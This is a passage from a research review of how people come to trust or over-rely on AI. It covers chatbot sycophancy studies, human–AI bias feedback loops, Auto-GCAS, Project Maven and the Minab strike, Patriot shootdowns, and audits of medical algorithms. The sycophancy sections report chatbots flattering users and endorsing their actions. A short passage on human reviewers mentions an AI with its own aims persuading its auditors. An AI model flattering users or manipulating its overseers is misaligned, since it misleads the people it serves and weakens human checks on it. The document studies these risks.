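*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed how a bias can grow as it passes from people to a machine and back. Fifty people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sad, but people chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time.

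The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. Imagine that the answers are completely random except that 53 per cent of them are "sad". The faces then offer no help in predicting an answer. A network that says "sad" 53 per cent of the time, at random, will match

0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 50.2 per cent

of the answers, while one that always says "sad" will match 53 per cent. Training rewards the better match. When the researchers trained a network on such data, it did call every group sad. With accurate answers and the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

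New participants then worked with the network trained on the original 50 people's answers. For each group of faces, they gave a first answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. The share of first answers that were "sad" rose from 49.9 per cent before they worked with the network to 61.4 per cent in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

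The experiment doesn't fully demonstrate a feedback loop, because it went from people to a network and back to people only once. Nobody trained a second network on the newly biased participants' responses to see whether the bias would keep growing. In real use, feedback about correct outcomes might also stop that growth.

The same process can improve judgement. In another experiment, people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, they overestimated by only about two points more than before. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot found that the two had influenced them equally.

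### AI that agrees with its users

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes it partly to training on human feedback. In the paper's example, a user asks whether films are getting longer or shorter, and the chatbot is likely to agree with whichever answer the user suggests.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Their trust was also 8 per cent higher in the chatbot's competence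 and 9 per cent higher in its morality.

It is unclear how much of this harm came from flattery. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the other chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot, so the critical chatbot may have made people humbler, rather than the flattering one making them surer of themselves.

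Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without AI, and their results are much more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot users to move apart.

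The likely explanation is that even slanted advice contains information, and people who expect flattery allow for it. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot made people more accurate. A chatbot told to flatter users more did less to bring their views together, but it did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot. Users also found it less useful and less enjoyable, which conflicts with the view that they always want more flattery.

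Evidence on political opinions is also mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, but Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on attitudes in those experiments, and only more explicitly sycophantic or critical models sometimes did. A quarrel with a friend may be different, because the chatbot gets only one side of the story and has few facts to add. If so, sycophancy would be most harmful where users have the most personal stake and the AI has the least information.

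### What trust contributes

If trust produced these effects, lowering it should weaken them. Glickman and Sharot tested something close to this by sometimes lying to participants about who had judged the faces.

| Who gave the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
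| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants changed their answers two to three times as often when they believed the other party was an AI, whether or not it was. The label and the answers themselves both contributed to the lasting bias, and the network's answers were more biased than people's.

Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test and got a different result. They told some of 801 participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but a flattering reply affected their view of the quarrel just as much under either label. In the faces task, participants saw only a one-word answer, so they had little besides its source to judge it by. A written reply gives reasons, which can persuade a reader who has little trust in its source. This may be why the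 label mattered in one experiment and not in the other, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Studies that measured trust instead of changing it have not settled whether trust makes people easier for AI to influence. In the study by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion moved people who trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and those who didn't by 0.021, a difference that could easily be chance. In Vicente and Matute's first two experiments, people who copied more of the AI's errors also thought it more accurate, but not in the third. Participants rated the AI's accuracy afterwards, so copying it may have raised their opinion of it, rather than a high opinion leading them to copy it.

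Trust therefore seems to matter most when people see an answer without reasons. Telling users that they are dealing with an AI, or persuading them to trust it less, does little to protect them against a system that gives reasons. Their beliefs about its motives may matter more. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective.

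### When the AI has already influenced the person checking it

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an AI's mistakes. This works only if the person's judgement is at least partly independent of the AI's. Vicente and Matute's third experiment gives an idea of how many more errors people might miss when it isn't. People who had never used the AI misjudged 7 per cent of the 40/60 images, while people who had just stopped using it misjudged 33 per cent. If both groups checked incorrect AI diagnoses of such images and approved any that matched their own, the first group would approve about seven of every 100 and the second about 33.

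Asking her to answer before she sees the AI's advice would not solve this. She couldn't copy the AI's answer to the current case, but she could still apply what she has picked up from hundreds of earlier ones. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, and their first answers still drifted. She is also unlikely to notice the change.

An organisation could look for drift in a reviewer's judgment by regularly giving her cases with known answers and no AI, or by having someone who doesn't use the system check a sample of its decisions. Warnings may also help, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found that they reduced how much of the bias people picked up. The reviewer need not avoid the system altogether, because working with an accurate one can make her a better judge, but she can't assume it is accurate when her job is to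 find that out.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with aims of its own could use persuasion on its auditors. Even without such aims, a model asked to defend a wrong decision can produce dozens of plausible claims in a few minutes. A checker who can question the system would do better to check a few of those claims against another source than to ask for more.

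## Studies of systems in use and reports of accidents

Most laboratory experiments on trust last a few hours, and the AI in them is wrong much more often than a system an organisation would keep. Field studies follow users for months or years while they do their own jobs. But many other things change in that time, and researchers can rarely compare the users with a similar group that had no AI. Accident reports trace one failure back through its causes. They can show how it happened but not how often such failures happen, because nobody investigates the days when the system worked.

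### A system that takes control from the pilot

The most thorough field research on trust in a military system concerns the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in 2014. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the system's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Earlier systems sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot act on.

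Auto-GCAS uses the aircraft's position and known performance, and a stored terrain map, to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If it predicts a crash, the system rolls the wings level at the last moment, pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity) and hands control back to the pilot. The pilot can override the system or switch it off.

Timing the pull-up is difficult, because one that comes too early is a false alarm that could spoil an attack. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the developers approached this problem by ranking three principles: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision comes last, which makes sense if pilots would otherwise switch the system off.

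To find out how early Auto-GCAS could pull up without annoying pilots, test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Auto-GCAS has to act within the "nuisance budget", which is the time between the moment when pilots would no longer find a pull-up annoying and the last moment when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground.

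Measuring the budget in seconds was new, since earlier efforts had used height above the ground. If two aircraft are 300 metres up, one descending at 25 metres a second and the other diving at 250, the first has 12 seconds left and the second has just over one. A system that acted at 300 metres would annoy the first pilot and might be too late for the second.

Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units. The developers estimated that it would have prevented up to 98 per cent of past crashes of this kind.

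### How F-16 pilots came to trust it

Lyons and colleagues first interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also knew its record in testing and liked that it pulled up as they would have. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move toward each other as a pull-up approaches, so the pilots could anticipate it.

Test pilots know a system far better than the squadrons that receive it, so a larger study followed ordinary F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, reported its first year. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarised all three. (AFRL is the Air Force Research Laboratory.)

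| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Activation rate | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, "moderate at best" |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high, and universal |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic pull-up. Few pilots had experienced one in the first year, and many knew little about the system. Early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with the system off, which is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. According to Lyons, the important factor after an error was whether pilots got technical information about its cause.

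Stories of the system saving pilots then spread through the squadrons. The tipping point was a cockpit video of a student losing consciousness during training and the aircraft recovering on its own. Instructors also told pilots to practise with a related function that performs the same recovery on request, so more pilots knew how the manoeuvre felt.

Nuisance activations affected trust in a more complicated way than the test pilots' answers suggest. In the second year, pilots grew concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation. They were still waiting for a fix in the third year, yet their trust was higher than ever. By then they understood the problem, could predict when it would occur and could do something about it. A false alarm seems to do less harm to trust when people know why it happens.

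It is harder to say whether the pilots' trust was well calibrated. One successful rescue is modest evidence of a system's reliability. Suppose a pilot thinks the system's success rate is equally likely to be 98 per cent or 50 per cent. After one save, the odds in favour of the higher rate should rise to about two to one, and watching the video again shouldn't change them further. Pilots had other evidence too, but Lyons's account gives the video a bigger role than this calculation would justify.

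Lyons and colleagues had also worried that pilots might trust the system too much and fly more aggressively because they expected it to save them. The arrowheads could make this worse by showing exactly how close to the ground a pilot could go. The yearly summaries report pilots' opinions of the system, but flight data would be a better test because it could show whether pilots flew lower or dived harder after getting it.

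The rise in trust has several possible causes, which the study could not separate. Training improved, pilots gained experience, and the researchers passed their results to the engineers, who improved the system. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half. If sceptics were more likely to stop answering, that alone would have raised average trust.

### The number of pilots saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto-GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, which brings the highest published count to 15 aircraft. The F-22 has one seat, so the total is 16 pilots. An older count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

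These counts are stronger evidence than most field records that lack a comparison group. Auto-GCAS acts only when a crash is seconds away, so it is fairly clear that an unconscious student would have crashed without it. Some of the saves may have involved conscious pilots who would have pulled up in time anyway. The total also leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

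It is uncertain how far the lessons apply to opaque systems. Auto-GCAS compares a predicted flight path with a map, and after an odd activation an engineer can work out what went wrong and tell the squadron. These explanations helped pilots keep trusting the system through its early errors. The developer of a neural network could often say only that the network had made a mistake.

### Polish doctors' detection rates without AI

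Field studies can also detect slow changes in users. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious areas on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who had begun using such a system became worse at working without it.

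The researchers used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether a colonoscopy included AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

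The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

One possible explanation is that the doctors had got used to the system's marks and searched less actively when there were none. This would resemble Skitka's finding that students stopped checking their gauges, except that the doctors' habit would have continued after the aid was gone.

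The main objection is that something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The study included 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have examined each patient less carefully. The second period was also a winter with a large wave of COVID-19, which could have affected who came in to be examined. If those patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would fall even if the doctors were as good as before.

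The colonoscopies done with AI give some support to this objection. Their detection rate was 25.3 per cent, higher than the 22.4 per cent without AI in the same months but lower than the 28.4 per cent before anyone had the system. In randomised trials, AI generally raises detection, so either the doctors' skills had declined too much for the AI to make up for it, or a change in patients or workload caused some of the fall in both groups.

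A stronger design would follow similar centres without AI through the same months. If their detection rate had also fallen by four points, only two of the six points could be due to AI. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or disappear once doctors adapted. The study is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI made these doctors worse.

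### Civilian deaths before and after Project Maven

The same problem affects attempts to judge AI in war from casualty records. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began in 2017 by using computer vision to find objects in drone video. Its advocates say that AI makes targeting more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, uses data from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and finds no evidence for this in Somalia.

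Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) compares alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's introduction there in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. That is the opposite of what anyone who expected AI to protect civilians would have predicted, but President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The records are evidence against any confident claim that Maven reduced civilian harm, but they can't show that Maven increased it.

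### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Investigators can examine a single accident in more detail than casualty totals provide. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), from Britain's Ministry of Defence, describes the first case. The Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad and covered many such missiles from around the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The Patriot sent the aircraft an electronic query to check whether it was friendly but received no reply, probably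 because the Tornado's equipment had a fault.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

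The failure had several causes. The classification rule was too broad, data that could have corrected it were missing, there was very little time, and the people checking the system had no independent source of information. The failure did not depend on an opaque model, since engineers could read the Patriot's rule and could have narrowed it before the war.

The Hornet case had a different cause. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). A battery's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between neighbouring radars. The crew had the system in automatic firing mode but held its launchers on standby. When an order came to make the launchers ready, the system fired without any further decision, and its missiles hit the Hornet.

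The false track was a data failure, but the failure of the human check is more interesting. Although a person was present throughout, no one decided to shoot. The people involved meant to prepare the launchers, and may not have realised that doing so in this mode amounted to permission to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among 60 Patriot fire units, so even a very unlikely error had many chances to occur. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, a rate that a test with a thousand friendly aircraft would probably miss. But the Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, so two of the 11 targets they are known to have engaged were friendly.

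Both rates are correct. A pilot planning a flight would care about the first, and a crew about to fire should care about the second. An accident report alone isn't enough to calculate either rate, because both calculations also need records of the flights and engagements that went well.

### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

Journalists' accounts of accidents are often less complete than official inquiries, and anonymous sources may know only part of what happened. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran because of a false intelligence report. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had not responded when The Straits Times published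 *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises the sources' account, in which an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst had AI write this up in the usual format of an intelligence report, which then circulated in the military. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and halted the operation.

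If this account is right, the first failure was in the model, which drew a false conclusion from its sources. Poor source material may have contributed, but nobody has published that material. The display made the error more dangerous because the report looked like any other, and officers expect a report in the standard format to be the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, says that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

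Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but the published account doesn't show whether the analyst accepted the answer without checking it or checked it and misjudged it. Keating notes that outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. Lack of time could also explain the error, since the incident happened during a war, but the sources don't describe a deadline.

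People failed to catch the false report at first, but later officials caught it because they went back to the underlying intelligence instead of judging the report by how convincing it was. This fits the experiments on advice, in which a fluent explanation could make an error harder to catch. It is impossible to estimate from this one case how many similar false reports go unnoticed. An error in a routine report that nobody acts on would never reach CNN, and neither would the reports that a chatbot got right.

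### What is known about the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026). Some other counts are higher.

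The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and the United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Much of what the public knows comes from officials speaking anonymously, but their accounts of the outdated data agree with each other and with satellite images.

The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. US databases still listed it as a military site. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders.

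Sources told CNN that the target database contained warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. According to Harici, a Turkish news site, the rules required a senior officer to approve a target before it went on the strike list, but this requirement did not protect the school.

### The dispute over Maven's role at Minab

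By 2026, Maven had grown from a programme for analysing drone video into the Maven Smart System. This software, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. Whether it contributed to the attack on the school is disputed.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) argued in March that AI was not responsible for the strike. His sources, who included former military officials who knew how the US selects targets, thought the site had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without comparing old and new images they had little reason to doubt the listing. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search would have turned up the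 school.

Later reports attribute a larger role to AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that Maven recommended the site as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon investigation found that AI-assisted targeting had contributed to the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he offered no new evidence.

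These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If people had listed the building as a military site in the database, Maven could have recommended it for that reason. The model would then have worked as intended on bad data. Its designers could still be at fault for building a system that recommended targets without checking how old the evidence was. Petraeus's point doesn't settle the matter, because a person who makes the final decision can still rely too much on a recommendation.

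The most important question is whether Maven's speed left people too little time to check the targets. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. A single team working 48 hours without a break would have had less than three minutes per target, and ten teams would have had less than half an hour. The military has not said how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took. If they had plenty of time, the main causes of the failure were the data and the commanders' decision to bypass the warnings, but if they had only a few minutes per target, the pace that Maven made possible was also a cause, even if every recommendation correctly reflected the database.

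The least is known about the display. Commanders had access to warnings, but it isn't clear whether one appeared next to this target or whether nearly every target had one. If a large share of the entries were out of date, commanders would have seen warnings constantly and might have come to treat them as routine, which is the same false-alarm problem that shaped Auto-GCAS.

### What the military changed after Minab

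Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Analysts get more information from public sources, which might have revealed the school. The military has also strengthened its review of planned targets before a strike.

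These changes address the outdated data more directly than they address the human check. Maven still cannot correct an entry in the military's official databases, so a flagged error remains there until somebody fixes it. Commanders also had warnings before the strike and went ahead. Additional warnings would help only if they are rare enough to be worth reading, or if an officer cannot approve the target until somebody has resolved them. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

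The military could test the new procedure in exercises, without waiting for another accident. It could take a long list of genuine targets, add sites known to have changed use, and count how many of the added sites reviewers remove when working at the pace of a real campaign.

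## Audits that trace bias and unpredictable behaviour

Bias is harder to spot than an accident because it only shows up across many cases. A doctor whose patient gets a low risk score can't tell whether the software tends to give low scores to sick people of that patient's race. Auditors look for such patterns by comparing a system's outputs with what later happened to thousands of people, or by changing one detail of an input to see whether the output changes.

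Audits are a good way to test critics' common claim that opaque systems make biased and unpredictable decisions because nobody can see how they work. Some audits trace a fault to its cause, which makes it possible to judge whether a readable model would have had the same fault.

### Predicting cost instead of need

American health systems run programmes that give extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a widely used version of this software by comparing its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients for the programme if their scores were in the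 top 3 per cent. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

The software didn't use race. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost, including poorer access to care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients.

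Suppose treating a chronic illness costs $3,000 a year in one group of patients and $2,400 in another group that finds it harder to see a doctor. A programme admits everyone with a predicted annual cost of at least $12,000. Patients in the first group qualify with four illnesses, but those in the second need five, even if every prediction is exactly right. If the programme instead predicted the number of illnesses and set the cut-off at four, patients in both groups would qualify with four.

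Obermeyer and colleagues tried this with the real data. They trained three new models, each to predict a different outcome and again without using race, and looked at the top 3 per cent of patients by each model's predictions.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
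| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It identified fewer of the expensive patients but more of the ill ones, whom the programme was meant to find. The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a mixture of cost and health, which cut by 84 per cent the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score.

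Doctors did little to correct the bias. The hospital asked them to consider everyone in roughly the top half of scores, and 19.2 per cent of the patients enrolled in the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health 26.9 per cent. Doctors may even adopt a system's bias, as volunteers did in the experiments with an invented disease.

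The bias did not depend on opacity, because a formula short enough to fit on a card would have had the same bias if it predicted cost. Someone who knew the model's target could have suspected the problem without seeing how the model worked. Developers can now check for it with fairly little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that identified the least biased of these three targets from a sample of 1,024 patients.

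### When two definitions of fairness conflict

Whether an audit finds bias can depend on how the auditor defines it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a public dispute of this kind over COMPAS, the tool for predicting rearrest that Rudin criticised. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial discrimination because its error rates differed between groups. The company behind the tool replied that its predictions were right equally often in each group.

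Both can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, the police rearrest 60 per cent of those a tool labels high risk and 20 per cent of those it labels low risk. If the police rearrest 500 people in the first group, the tool must have labelled 750 people high risk, including 300 of the 500 who were not rearrested. If they rearrest 300 people in the second group, it must have labelled 250 high risk, including 100 of the 700 who were not rearrested. People labelled high risk are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups, but a person who would not be rearrested has a 60 per cent chance of being labelled high risk in the first group and a 14 per cent chance in the second.

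Mathematicians have proved that no tool, readable or opaque, can satisfy both definitions of fairness unless it makes no errors or the groups have the same underlying rate of the predicted outcome. An auditor has to choose the definition that suits the decision, and a developer can usually find one that makes its product look fair. For example, the health software passed a test when it was based on cost but failed the same test when it was based on illness.

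### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A model can also do well in testing by using a shortcut, a clue that happens to accompany the right answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink helped to predict the diagnosis. The network is supposed to help doctors make that judgement, so in use the ink wouldn't be there yet.

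The hospital or the scanner can provide a similar clue. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients at a specialist hospital have a disease, compared with 50 of 1,000 at a general clinic. A network that had learned only to give images from the hospital's scanner a higher score would reach an AUC of 0.72 on the combined images. Within either place, its AUC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing. An auditor could find the problem by scoring each place separately, but not by pooling new images from the same two places.

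A readable model would help more here than it would with the wrong target. If a formula had a term for ink, a dermatologist could see it and object. An image network has no weight labelled "ink", so the auditor has to suspect ink first and then compare the network's results with and without it. Rudin cites a similar case, an X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable".

### Models with the same score that behave differently

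Ink would mislead almost any network trained on those photographs, because using it improves the test score. D'Amour and colleagues mainly address a different problem, which they call underspecification. Several rules perform equally well on the training data and the test, and which one the model learns depends on chance.

Even formulas that anyone can read can fit the training data equally well and then disagree on new data. Suppose an engine monitor uses two temperature readings, a and b, which were always equal in the training data. The formulas 2a, 2b and a + b then fit every training case equally well. On a new engine where a is 10 and b is 40, they give 20, 80 and 50. D'Amour and colleagues show the same effect in simple models, including one from medical genomics.

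To look for underspecification, researchers trained an image classifier 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. The 50 copies had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, their average accuracy was 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

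They found something similar in a system intended for real patients. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but quite different calibration on the fifth. Only 287 images came from the new camera, so the size of these differences is uncertain, though chance is unlikely to explain them entirely.

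Seeds can affect bias too. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of a language model to judge how similar two sentences were, and all of them did about equally well on the standard test. The researchers then checked whether each copy rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other jobs. The correlation between a copy's answers and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some copies therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, a difference the standard test did not detect.

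A developer should therefore audit the exact copy that people will use, and audit it again after retraining. Underspecification can also be useful. If some copies handle a new camera better without losing accuracy elsewhere, the developer can choose one of those. But this requires testing the copies with the new camera, which the developer may not have before deployment.

### The Epic sepsis model

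Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that updates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 6,971 patients, only about one in eight of whom had sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had it.

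Much of the gap between the accuracy Epic claimed for its sepsis model and the accuracy measured at Michigan came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition. Distribution shift may also have contributed, because Michigan's patients may have differed from those in Epic's training data, which Healthcare Innovation reports came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

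The sepsis model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Like surgical ink, such an order reveals what the doctor already suspects, so the model had a poor target and probably a shortcut as well.

The better evidence of distribution shift comes from comparing hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external checks of the model with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, but the differences between sites were far too large to be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several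 conditions.

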